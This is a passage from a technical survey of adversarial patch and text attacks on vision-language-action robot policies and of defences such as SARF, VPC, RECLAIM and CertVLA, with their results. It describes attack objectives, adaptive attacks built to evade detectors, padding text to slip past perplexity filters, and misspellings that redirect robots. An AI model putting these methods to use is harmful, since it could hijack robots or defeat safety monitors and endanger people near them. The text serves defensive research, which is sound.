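The defence helped a lot on the Spatial tasks but little on the Long ones, where the robot still failed in more than 90% of trials. UADA, which targets the model's output, did more damage to the retrained model than EDPA did. Retraining worked best against random patches. With a random patch, the original model succeeded in 53.3% of trials and the retrained model in 72.9%, almost as often as without one.

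Retraining lowered clean performance by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, but the change ranged from a loss of 5.3 points on the Object tasks to a gain of 4.1 on the Goal tasks. The gain may be due to a low baseline, because other groups measured about 79% for the original model on Goal, not 73.1%. With the higher baseline, the retrained model would be slightly worse on Goal too.

Xu and colleagues also point out that a patch sometimes covers an important object during training. The second term then trains the encoder to produce the features of the hidden object, which could make the encoder worse.

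### AGSD and the policy's attention

In August 2026, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argued that restoring features is not enough, because a patch can still draw the policy's attention away from the objects that matter. To test this, they designed an attack called Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD). In simplified form, the attacker maximises

$$0.8\,\bar{A}_{\text{patch}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{misalign}}.$$

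$\bar{A}_{\text{patch}}$ is the average attention from the positions where the model produces its action to the patch, over the last three attention layers. The other two losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{misalign}}$, resemble EDPA's contrastive and alignment losses. The attacker needs the language backbone to compute the attention, so AGSD requires more access than EDPA.

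Both attacks, AGSD and EDPA, made OpenVLA fail every trial. OpenVLA-OFT failed 97.7% of trials on average under AGSD and 64.8% under EDPA. For π0, the rates were 62.6% and 46.1%. Zhang, Yin and colleagues describe these results as transfer between models, but they also show patches they optimised on OpenVLA-OFT itself, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from transfer.

### How SARF repairs attention

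Their defence, Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF), also trains only the vision encoder. The original model, the teacher, sees the clean image, and the model in training, the student, sees the disturbed one. Training reduces three differences between them:

- **Features.** The student's feature vector for each image cell should point in the same direction as the teacher's.
- **Attention.** The action positions should divide their attention among the image cells as they do in the teacher. This term has the largest weight. The attention arises in the frozen backbone, so the encoder has to learn to produce features that the backbone attends to normally.
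- **Geometry.** Cells that resemble each other in the teacher should resemble each other in the student. The loss gives each pair of cells the weight $(m_i m_j)^2$, where $m_i$ is the attention that the teacher's instruction words give to cell $i$. A pair with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a weight of about 0.52, and a pair with 0.1 and 0.8 gets only 0.006, so the background hardly counts.

The next table compares OpenVLA's average success rate across the four LIBERO sets, again calculated from failure rates. Zhang, Yin and colleagues optimised a new AGSD patch against the SARF model, so SARF's AGSD result comes from an adaptive attack (one rebuilt with knowledge of the defence).

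| Patch | No defence | EDPA fine-tuning | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 73.3% | 76.6% |
| Random | 50.5% | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| UADA | 2.7% | 21.7% | 73.2% |
| UPA | 2.7% | 38.6% | 74.0% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% | 72.6% |
| AGSD | 0% | 3.5% | 71.4% |

With the SARF defence, the AGSD attack made the robot fail only about 7% of the tasks it could otherwise do. SARF barely reduced the robot's performance when it was not under attack.

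Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested the defence on the Spatial tasks with one loss removed at a time. Without the attention loss, success under AGSD fell from 83.0% to 12.5%, close to the 9.8% that EDPA fine-tuning achieved on the same tasks. They conclude that stabilising the model's attention is far more effective than aligning its features. However, the attention loss alone gave only 45.6% success under AGSD and 65.3% without a patch. Removing the feature loss also reduced success without a patch, from 85.6% to 68.4%. The defence therefore needs both losses. The test used only random patches and AGSD, so it does not show how much the attention loss helps against attacks that don't target attention.

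### Protection against one attack only

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, compared the two defences again in November. On OpenVLA's Goal tasks, EDPA fine-tuning, which trains the model on EDPA patches, gave 60.4% success under EDPA but only 2.8% under AGSD. SARF gave 74.6% under EDPA and 73.0% under AGSD.

The 60.4% is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' earlier results, which imply 26.1% for the same defence, attack and tasks. On the Long tasks, the corresponding figures are 27.6% and 8.8%. The difference may arise because Zhang, Yang and colleagues optimised their patches on the undefended model, and patches optimised on the defended model would normally do more damage. On either set of figures, the fine-tuned model resisted EDPA far better than AGSD.

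The weakness probably arises because EDPA fine-tuning brings features close to their clean values without restoring them exactly. EDPA is designed to make the overall shift in the features large, and the fine-tuning reduces that shift. AGSD can still use a smaller shift if that shift attracts attention, and it can find such shifts because its gradient passes through the backbone.

The reason SARF covers more attacks is less clear, because the paper does not specify which patches the student was trained on. If they were AGSD patches, then SARF was trained on the same attack it resisted, as EDPA fine-tuning was, and its performance against UADA and UPA is better evidence of broad protection. Training with EDPA's simpler objective on AGSD patches would show how much of SARF's advantage comes from its losses rather than its training patches. The nearest available test is the version of SARF without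 the attention loss, and its poor result suggests that the losses matter.

A related defence, *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026), adds a loss that trains the student to match how the teacher's attention changes from one frame to the next, so that the policy doesn't stay fixed on the patch. Under an adaptive attack that adds a smoothness term to AGSD, average success was 74.1% with this loss and 71.4% without it.

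*VLAGuard* does not provide independent support for SARF. Jinquan Zhang is an author of all three papers, and *VLAGuard* reports the same failure rates for its attack on undefended models as the SARF paper reports for AGSD. Its table of defences also appears to contain copying errors, because several figures for EDPA fine-tuning on the Object and Long tasks match the SARF paper's figures for a different attack or a different defence. No group outside this laboratory is known to have tested SARF.

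### Moving a defence to another task

Adversarial fine-tuning is expensive, and a company may have a separate policy for each job. Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked whether a defence learned on one set of tasks can protect a policy trained for different ones.

They start with a policy for the Spatial tasks and fine-tune its encoder against EDPA. If $\theta_1$ holds the encoder's weights before this training and $\theta_1^R$ the weights after it, the defence update is the difference

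$$\Delta_1 = \theta_1^R - \theta_1.$$

Adding $\Delta_1$ to the encoder of a policy for the Goal tasks gives that policy some of the same protection without any training on attacked Goal images. The two encoders must have the same architecture and starting weights, so that each number in the update has a matching weight in the target policy.

With a second update, $\Delta_2$, from the Object tasks, the obvious next step is to average the two. But the average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. The updates had an average length of 10.6 and a cosine similarity of only 0.094, so they were nearly at right angles. Two vectors of exactly that length have an average of length

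$$10.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.094}{2}} \approx 7.84,$$

which matches the measured value. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore keep the direction of the average and multiply it by about 1.35 to restore its length to 10.6.

They tested the result on OpenVLA-OFT with one fixed EDPA patch in each of the two camera images. The patches had been optimised on the undefended target policy.

| Encoder | Goal, no patch | Goal, fixed patches | Long, no patch | Long, fixed patches |
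|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| With the Spatial update | 93.0% | 87.2% | 90.2% | 68.6% |
| With the Object update | 92.8% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 60.6% |
| With the plain average | 94.6% | 76.6% | 90.4% | 62.0% |
| With the average, length restored | 97.2% | 95.4% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| EDPA fine-tuning on the target tasks | 96.4% | 96.2% | 92.6% | 85.2% |

A single borrowed update protects the policy against these patches. The plain average of the two updates does worse than the Spatial update alone, but restoring its length makes it much better. Multiplying the average by 1.25 or 1.41 worked nearly as well, so the factor does not have to be exact. Multiplying it by 2, which is the same as adding the two updates, reduced success under attack to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long and harmed clean performance.

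A borrowed defence is weak against the same attacks as the original. On OpenVLA's Goal tasks, updates borrowed from EDPA fine-tuning gave 59.2% task success under the EDPA attack but 2.0% under AGSD. Updates borrowed from SARF gave 72.4% under EDPA and 71.8% under AGSD.

### Results when the attacker adapts

A patch optimised on the original encoder may fail on a changed encoder simply because it was fitted to the original. Xu and colleagues saw this effect without any defence. Their patches built on the base version of OpenVLA caused fewer failures on versions trained further on LIBERO. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not test a random weight change of the same magnitude as the one from retraining, which would show how much of the protection against fixed patches comes from this mismatch.

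They did run adaptive attacks, optimising new EDPA patches against each defended policy with the same number of steps as before.

| Encoder | Goal, adaptive patches | Long, adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| With the Spatial update | 72.6% | 34.6% |
| With the plain average | 61.4% | 28.6% |
| With the average, length restored | 81.2% | 46.6% |
| EDPA fine-tuning on the target tasks | 85.4% | 43.8% |

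On the Long tasks, success with EDPA fine-tuning fell from 85.2% under fixed patches to 43.8% under adaptive ones, and success with the transferred update fell from 79.4% to 46.6%. With 500 trials per figure, the 2.8-point difference between the two defences under adaptive patches could easily be chance. Both still did much better than the original policy, so some of the protection is real, but it looked almost twice as large under fixed patches.

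Even the adaptive figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker optimised the two cameras' patches separately and used only EDPA's objective. AGSD gets past EDPA fine-tuning on OpenVLA even without adapting, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not test it on OpenVLA-OFT.

Developers who publish the retrained encoder's weights should expect adaptive attacks, so they should judge the defence by its results against those attacks. If the weights stay private, attackers have to work from an older version of the encoder, and the fixed-patch results are a better guide.

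Against SARF, by contrast, adapting the patch did not help the attacker. On the Goal tasks, the robot succeeded in 73.0% of trials under the fixed AGSD patch in the November study and 73.5% under the adaptive one in the August study. On the Long tasks, it succeeded in 43.2% of trials in both studies. SARF may leave little to exploit, or the adaptive search may have got stuck, as many attacks did on the classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues later broke. The August study adapted only AGSD, using its original objective. Optimising an output attack such as UADA afresh against the SARF model would be a useful test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues list adaptive attacks by other groups as future work.

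### Trials on a real robot arm

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried transferred updates on π0, which controlled a PiPER tabletop arm with two cameras. They ran 100 trials per condition on each of four tasks, and each policy received updates learned on two of the other tasks. Average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with a printed EDPA patch. The transferred update raised success under attack to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from fine-tuning on the target task.

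A single borrowed update raised it only to 27.5%, a much smaller gain than in simulation. So combining updates seems to matter more on the real arm, though the comparison in simulation used a different policy.

In SARF's physical trials, on three tasks with the same type of arm, a printed AGSD patch reduced success from 72.0% to 23.0%. SARF restored it to 65.0%, compared with 40.7% for EDPA fine-tuning. The two experiments cannot be used to rank the methods, even though SARF's results look stronger, because they used different attacks and tasks. Neither experiment has reported results for a random printed patch or for the defended robot without a patch. SARF's trials used the same printed patch for every defence, so they do not show how a real robot would perform against an adaptive patch.

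### Defences for accidental disturbances

Two other methods change internal features to make policies more reliable in poor conditions. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *StableVLA* that image noise does much of its damage at the projector, which passes visual features to the language model. They added a filter alongside the projector. The filter measures how strongly each feature component varies with the others across the image and suppresses components that vary on their own, which are more likely to be noise.

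The filter raised average success on LIBERO from 40.3% to 67.4% under the most severe blur, noise and other image corruptions, even though the policy had not been trained on corrupted images. This does not show that the filter would stop an adversarial patch. It relies on noise being unrelated to the structure of the scene, but an attacker can choose a pattern whose features vary together as an object's would.

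Guo and colleagues retrain the policy itself in RobustVLA, the defence they published with their benchmark of 17 disturbances. For π0, part of their training minimises

$$\max_{\omega}\ \left\| v(A^{\tau}, \omega(o)) - (A - \epsilon) \right\|^2,$$

which is π0's ordinary training loss with a disturbance $\omega$ applied to the observation $o$. The policy thus learns to keep the velocity correct when its input changes. The training favours whichever type of disturbance currently raises the loss most, while still trying the others. It also adds faint noise to the image, optimised to raise this same loss, and a separate term trains the policy against worst-case changes to the recorded actions.

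Average success under the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbances fell from 96.0% to 95.5%. The gains varied widely by disturbance. With dead pixels in the image, success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. Under an external force on the arm, which the training did not include, it rose from 37.1% to 40.8%.

### No known test against denoising attacks

Tae and Lee's DRIFT patch attacks the velocity in π0 and π0.5. RobustVLA comes closest to a defence against it, because it trains the network to keep that velocity correct. But RobustVLA's optimised image noise changes pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, while DRIFT completely replaces a small region of the image. The 17 disturbances in RobustVLA's benchmark include no optimised patch, and DRIFT appeared ten months after RobustVLA.

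None of these defences is known to have been tested against an attack on the denoising process. Zhang, Yin and colleagues applied SARF only to OpenVLA and say that using it on flow-matching policies would first require finding the equivalent attention pathway. Zhang, Yang and colleagues retrained π0, raising its success under EDPA from 49.6% to 89.8% on the Goal tasks and from 32.8% to 71.4% on the Long tasks. On the Long tasks, success without an attack fell from 81.0% to 75.8%. However, EDPA is a much weaker attack on π0 than DRIFT, so these results are little evidence of how the retrained model would perform under DRIFT.

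Retraining the encoder could in principle stop DRIFT as well. The patch can affect the velocity only through the visual features, so it would have no effect if the encoder restored them perfectly. But the restoration is approximate, and an attacker could use DRIFT's gradient to find which of the remaining errors disturb the velocity most, just as they could use AGSD's to find which attract attention. Optimising a new DRIFT patch against the fine-tuned π0 would test whether this attack works.

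## Defences that check inputs and features while the robot runs

A run-time check examines each camera image or instruction for signs of an attack before the robot acts on it, without changing the policy's weights. Retraining does change the weights, so developers have to repeat or transfer it for every new policy. Robots have an advantage over image classifiers here, because their joint sensors measure the arm's actual position, and a sticker on the table cannot falsify those readings.

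### Comparing the camera image with the joint readings

In November 2026, a group at the University of Arizona introduced a defence called visual-proprioceptive consistency (VPC) in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. VPC compares where the robot should appear in the image with where the vision encoder's features place it. The group found that patches from quite different attacks all distort how the encoder represents the robot. UADA and UPA-RFAS patches produce features like those of a second robot, while VLA-Hijack suppresses the features of the real one.

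The software calculates the robot's expected position in the image from points on a 3D model of the wrist, palm and gripper. It uses the joint readings to find each point's position in space, then the camera's known position and lens settings to find the point's position in the image. Every image cell that contains at least one point belongs to the expected robot region.

The defender prepares the other half of the comparison in advance by running the encoder on 1,000 clean training frames for each set of tasks. This gives two groups of feature vectors, one from cells showing the robot and one from the background. For a new image, the software measures how far each cell's features $z_k$ are from each group. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if the group rarely varies in that direction. If $D_R$ and $D_B$ are the squared distances to the robot group and the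 background group, the robot-likeness of cell $k$ is

$$R_k = D_B(z_k) - D_R(z_k).$$

A softmax turns these scores into weights $w_k$. The inconsistency score is then

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, d_k^2},$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from cell $k$ to the nearest cell of the expected region, and zero inside it.

If 95% of the weight lies on the arm and the other 5% lies two cells away, the score is √(0.05 × 2²) ≈ 0.45. If a patch eight cells from the arm attracts 40% of the weight and the rest stays on the arm, the score rises to √(0.4 × 8²) ≈ 5.1.

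The defender also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. The Arizona group set it without using any attacks. They pasted random noise patches into clean images and chose a threshold that raised false alarms on at most 5% of them. With this threshold, VPC flagged 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames.

### Masking the suspicious cells

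After an alarm, the software looks for the patch by computing how strongly each pixel affects the inconsistency score. It averages the gradient over 16 noisy copies of the image to make the estimate more reliable. The real robot also affects the score strongly, so the software excludes the region where the robot is expected to appear and ranks the remaining cells.

The software then masks the highest-ranked cell, recomputes the score, and continues down the list until the score falls below the threshold or it reaches a fixed limit. It masks a cell by setting the attention that other cells give it to zero in every layer of the vision encoder, leaving the pixels unchanged. This stops the patch from affecting the features of the rest of the scene. The process takes many extra passes through the encoder, but none through the much larger language backbone.

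### Detectors that use only the image

The Arizona group compared VPC with five detectors that do not use joint readings. Deep kNN measures how far an image's features are from those of known clean images. Feature Squeezing transforms the image slightly and checks whether the prediction changes. ARMOR looks for unusual attention patterns, Jedi for regions with unusually high entropy (irregular, information-rich pixels), and LGS for abrupt local changes in brightness or colour.

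The table shows the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked frame as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The "second arm" is an unoptimised picture of another robot arm added to the scene.

| Detector | OpenVLA, UADA | OpenVLA, EDPA | OpenVLA, second arm | π0, EDPA | π0, second arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
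| VPC | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Deep kNN | 0.952 | 0.994 | 0.781 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.533 | 0.711 | 0.621 |
| ARMOR | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.509 | 0.513 | 0.477 |
| Jedi | 0.951 | 0.979 | 0.501 | 0.985 | 0.497 |
| LGS | 0.752 | 0.445 | 0.502 | 0.765 | 0.543 |

Deep kNN detects optimised patches almost as well as VPC, and slightly better on π0, where the patches look very irregular. VPC is clearly better at detecting the second arm, which looks natural and has little that the other detectors can pick up. This test also suits VPC best, because VPC checks for robot-like features in the wrong place.

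### Recovery in simulation and on a real arm

Detection is only useful if the robot can then finish its task. The next table gives the average of the task success rates on the four LIBERO sets.

| Attack | OpenVLA, undefended | OpenVLA, VPC | π0, undefended | π0, VPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| UADA | 0.0% | 64.3% | not tested | not tested |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
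| UPA-RFAS | 0.0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| Second arm | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

VPC restored most of the performance lost under every attack and did not measurably reduce it when there was no attack. Occasional false alarms seem to do little harm. At the rate measured on OpenVLA's Long tasks (2.3% of frames), a 500-step episode would have about a dozen false alarms, yet success on those tasks did not fall.

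In the real-robot test, OpenVLA controlled a WidowX arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. With the defence running, VPC detected the attack in all 20 trials and the robot completed the task in 16. The recovery is large, but it was measured on only one task and one attack. The Arizona group did not report how the robot performed with a random printed patch, or with the defence running and no patch.

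### What an attacker could try

An attacker who knows about the check can add the inconsistency score to the attack's loss and look for a patch that makes the robot fail without raising the score. The Arizona group tried this with UADA on OpenVLA's Spatial tasks. With a weak penalty, the patch still worked but VPC detected it, and once the penalty was strong enough for the patch to avoid detection, the patch was hardly more harmful than random noise. This is encouraging because the attacker had full knowledge of the score and could use its gradient. But the test covered one attack on one set of tasks, and the attacker did not try to exploit the masking step, for example by making it hide the object the robot needs.

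The defence can also miss an attack that changes only how the model perceives objects. ADVEDM, for instance, hides a single object, so the robot would still appear in the right place. The Arizona group acknowledge this gap but argue that such attacks are harder to reuse because they need detailed knowledge of the task.

VPC also depends on accurate camera calibration. If something knocks the camera, the expected region moves away from the real arm and the score rises as it would under attack. In simulation, a rotation of 5 degrees gave an AUROC of about 0.95. VPC is therefore useful for detecting a displaced camera, but the score alone does not show whether the cause is a patch or camera movement. VPC also relies on the joint readings, so an attacker who can falsify them could defeat the check.

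The study reports no test with a patch in a wrist camera's view, which is where DRIFT, the attack on denoising, places its patch. VPC may have difficulty there. The gripper stays in nearly the same part of a wrist image however the arm moves, so the joint readings give little information about where it should appear. DRIFT's patch also lies over the gripper, and robot-like features inside the expected region add nothing to VPC's inconsistency score and are never masked. In the tests of different patch positions, VPC worked well even close to the arm, but the nearest patches were at least one cell away from the expected region.

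### Checks without an independent reference

A consistency check is much easier to defeat when the attacker can influence every measurement it uses. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a plan in words before it acts. Their monitor checked whether the plan matched the instruction, mainly by comparing the objects named in each.

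When an attacker replaced the object in the plan with another one, the monitor detected the change almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996). When the attacker also put the correct object's name back somewhere in the corrupted plan, the AUROC fell to 0.493, no better than guessing, and the robot's performance suffered just as much. The monitor was also poor at detecting adversarial noise in the camera image, with an AUROC of at most 0.692. Trinh and colleagues explain that the plan and the action change together because both come from the same disturbed visual features, whereas a joint sensor's readings do not.

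A detector can also look for traces of a patch inside the policy. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, trained a linear classifier on the average of π0.5's internal vectors at one layer. It flagged 82% to 85% of frames with a UADA patch and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of the others. After an alarm, the defence weakens one internal feature that tends to be active when a patch is present.

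The defence helped a little when the patch appeared only briefly. When the patch appeared ten times for ten frames each, the defence raised π0.5's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%. When the patch stayed in view throughout, as a sticker would, the defence lowered success from 12.4% to 9.0%. For a second policy, SmolVLA, with patches in both its main and wrist views, the defence raised success against brief attacks by at most 1.4 points. Finding a patch is evidently easier than repairing the features it has disturbed. The classifier flagged every frame with random noise but only 6% of frames with a plain white patch, so it may mostly recognise the texture of its training patches.

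### Trying out repairs on the image

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses joint readings and the policy's own attention to find parts of the image that persistently attract attention but do not contain the robot's arm. It tries up to nine repairs on each part, such as blurring it, greying it out or filling it in from the surroundings. It favours repairs that reduce the policy's attention to that part and make its choice of action more certain.

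On OpenVLA, this raised the success rate under the UADA attack from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.75% without an attack. PAD, an older method that finds and blacks out patches using a separate image model, reached 40.8%. However, Zhu and colleagues used patches prepared in advance and did not report a test against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The average time per control step rose from 265 to 549 milliseconds. Most steps took no longer than usual, but every twentieth step, when the software compares repairs, took almost six seconds. A robot that stops this often could still sort objects on a table, but could not react to a person reaching into its workspace.

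The repairs can also damage a clean image. On the Long tasks without a patch, success fell from 50% to 30%. The difference is only four trials out of 20, but tests with harmless scrambled or grey patches, at 60 trials each, showed a similar drop of 25 points. Long tasks give the software more chances to hide something the robot needs.

### CertVLA and guarantees against any small patch

None of these defences rules out that a better patch would succeed. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) aimed for a guarantee that holds for every patch up to a chosen size, whatever its pattern. Hui Lu, the first author, also led the work on the UPA-RFAS attack.

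The method adapts PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers. It uses a set of overlapping masks, each of which blanks out one square of the image, arranged so that at least one mask completely covers any permitted patch. If the masks have side $M$ and lie $s$ pixels apart, they cover every patch with a side of up to

$$P = M - s + 1.$$

Masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart, for example, cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

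The defender does not know which mask hides the patch, so the software tries them in pairs. It applies mask $i$ and records the policy's action $A_i$. It then adds each mask $j$ in turn and records $A_{i,j}$. One of these second masks must cover the patch, so the attacker could not have influenced the action it produces. If $A_i$ is close to every $A_{i,j}$, it is therefore close to that action. The robot then carries out $A_i$, and the software certifies it.

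For a classifier, "close" means the same label. A robot's movements vary continuously, so Lu and colleagues require

$$d(A_{i,j}, A_i) \leq \tau\, Q_{i,j},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the actions, $Q_{i,j}$ is a high but normal difference for that pair of masks on clean images, and $\tau$ sets the overall tolerance. If no mask passes, the robot carries out the most consistent action found, without a certificate. An episode counts as certified only if every action in it passes.

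The certificate guarantees consistent actions but not success at the task. If the masks hide the object, a robot could consistently reach for the wrong place, so to succeed, the policy must also work with parts of its view missing. Lu and colleagues therefore trained OpenVLA further on masked images. The table shows average results on LIBERO. "Certified" counts only successful episodes with a certificate for every action.

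| Policy | Patch attack: success | Patch attack: certified | Texture attack: success | Texture attack: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (trained on masked images) | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

OpenVLA's 94% is higher than the success rates other groups measured for the ordinary model without an attack, so the extra training must account for part of it. The certified rates are also surprisingly high. Lu and colleagues chose $\tau$ so that a clean episode has at least a 50% chance of passing, and their calibration method should keep the true chance close to 50%. Rates above 90% under attack suggest that the test episodes were easier to certify than the calibration episodes, or that there were few calibration episodes.

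A real arm controlled by π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without an attack, 4 of 10 with a patch, and 6 of 10 with a patch and the defence. Only 3 of the 10 attacked trials were both successful and certified.

In tests of how the settings affect the results, Lu and colleagues used a size limit of 38 pixels per side, about 3% of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The 50-pixel patches in many attack papers would exceed it. Raising the limit lowered both success and certified success. The guarantee extends to wrist cameras, where DRIFT's 32-pixel patch for π0 would fit within the limit but its 64-pixel patch for π0.5 would not. A sticker also looks larger as the camera approaches it, so one that is within the limit at the start of a task may later exceed it.

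Certification takes a lot of computation. With $K$ masks, certifying one action takes between $K+2$ and $K^2+K+1$ runs of the policy, depending on how soon a mask passes. One setting in the study used 64 masks, which requires between 66 and 4,161 runs. At the 265 milliseconds per run that Zhu and colleagues measured for OpenVLA, running these one after another would take between 17 seconds and 18 minutes. Running many in parallel would be faster, and policies that output several movements at once need fewer certificates. Even so, the method is currently better suited to slow, high-stakes movements than to continuous control.

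### Filters and paraphrasing for adversarial text

The VIMA prefix enters through the instruction, so none of these image defences would stop it. Two defences first proposed for language models could apply here. A perplexity filter rejects improbable text, and a paraphraser rewrites the instruction before the policy receives it.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the $n$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the perplexity is

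$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big).$$

If each token of an eight-token instruction has a probability of 0.1, the instruction's perplexity is 10. Adding a 25-token nonsense prefix whose tokens each have a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to almost 1,900, which a filter would easily detect.

Because perplexity is an average, an attacker can lower it by adding ordinary tokens. Adding 100 to this example lowers it to about 37. A perplexity filter flagged almost all the optimised strings in *GhostPrompt* (2026), an attack on vision-language models, but repeating the ordinary part of the prompt four times lowered the perplexity and let some attacks through. The filter also rejected too many harmless prompts. Perplexity filters can also miss fluent attack text, because it contains nothing improbable to detect. In *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large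 Vision-Language Models* (2025), all the attack prompts passed such a filter.

Robot instructions are usually short and similar, so a filter for a robot could be stricter than one for a chatbot. It would still have trouble with some legitimate commands, such as those in VIMA's Novel Noun task, which use made-up words that any language model would assign a low probability.

A paraphraser destroys the exact sequence of tokens that the attacker optimised. It would probably drop a string of unrelated fragments or turn it into something harmless. But Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues showed on VIMA in 2024 that rewording has its own risks for robots. A paraphraser might avoid the most harmful rewordings, but it would have to preserve every object and location exactly.

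There is no known test of a perplexity filter or a paraphraser on a robot policy. The closest evidence comes from *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, which tested simpler text-cleaning defences on π0.5. Its attacks are small misspellings, usually in the destination's name, that make the robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. The attacker searched for new misspellings against each defence.

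| Treatment of the instruction | Attack success | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100.0% |
| Removing extra spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Removing punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correcting the spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Replacing it with the nearest approved command | 7.4% | 94.2% |

The last method should also work well against a nonsense prefix, because the policy only receives commands from the approved list. The attacker would have to make the software choose the wrong command. The method also makes the robot less flexible. If the list has no command for "next to", a user who asks for a mug next to a plate may get it on the plate. This matters little for a factory robot with 20 fixed jobs, but for a household robot that is supposed to understand any request, it would remove much of the reason for using a language model.
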